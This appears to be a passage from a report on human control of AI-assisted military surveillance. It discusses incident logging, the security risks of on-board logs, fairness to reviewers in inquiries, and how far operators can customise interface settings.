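Accident investigations provide the best evidence for logging who decided what on a mission. A public record of each command might have shortened the dispute over whether people or an automatic mode launched the missile that hit the F/A-18 in 2003. Boardman and McNeish list recording who is responsible for an AI system's effects and analysing critical incidents among the ways to keep control over it. JSP 936 requires auditable evidence for yearly statements of ethical assurance, but its public text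 sets out no specific duty to keep such a log.

Storage is cheap compared with aircraft, but keeping a log on board creates a security risk, because an enemy who recovers a wreck could learn from it what the software can recognise. Sending the log home and encrypting the copy on board would reduce that risk, except when the link fails.

Logs can also be unfair to the reviewer. They record the reviewer's last click to the second but may contain nothing about the engineer who chose the threshold or the commander who demanded 200 labels by noon. An inquiry that relies only on such a log will tend to blame the reviewer. The log should therefore include the test results, the threshold and the orders that set the pace, and someone outside the chain of command should hold a copy.

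### One screen for cautious and bold operators

Operators differ greatly in how they weigh danger, time and control, as the players in the Georgia Tech game did. In the Dutch workshop, one soldier would always put care before speed, while another thought that troops who wanted to avoid all risk should have stayed at home. A default setting that suits one operator will annoy another, who may work around it.

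One option is software that adapts to each operator, but in the town-search experiments, participants trusted the robot as much when it used a sensible fixed starting point as when it adapted to them. Those experiments varied the robot's advice, not the screen layout, so they are only weak evidence about interfaces.

Operators can reasonably be allowed to adjust what mainly affects themselves, such as how often the aircraft reports or how closely they steer it. Within the commander's limits, they might also choose how readily to risk the aircraft. The threshold for "hostile" and the evidence required to report it should be the same for every operator, because the fishing crew bears the risk and has no say in who is on duty.

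Even harmless interface settings add to the testing. Three settings with four options each produce 64 versions of the interface, and no buyer will test every version on 1,500 vessels. Two or three presets would cover much of the difference between operators, and testers could try each preset with real crews. A crew taking over mid-mission could also quickly see which preset the previous crew had used.
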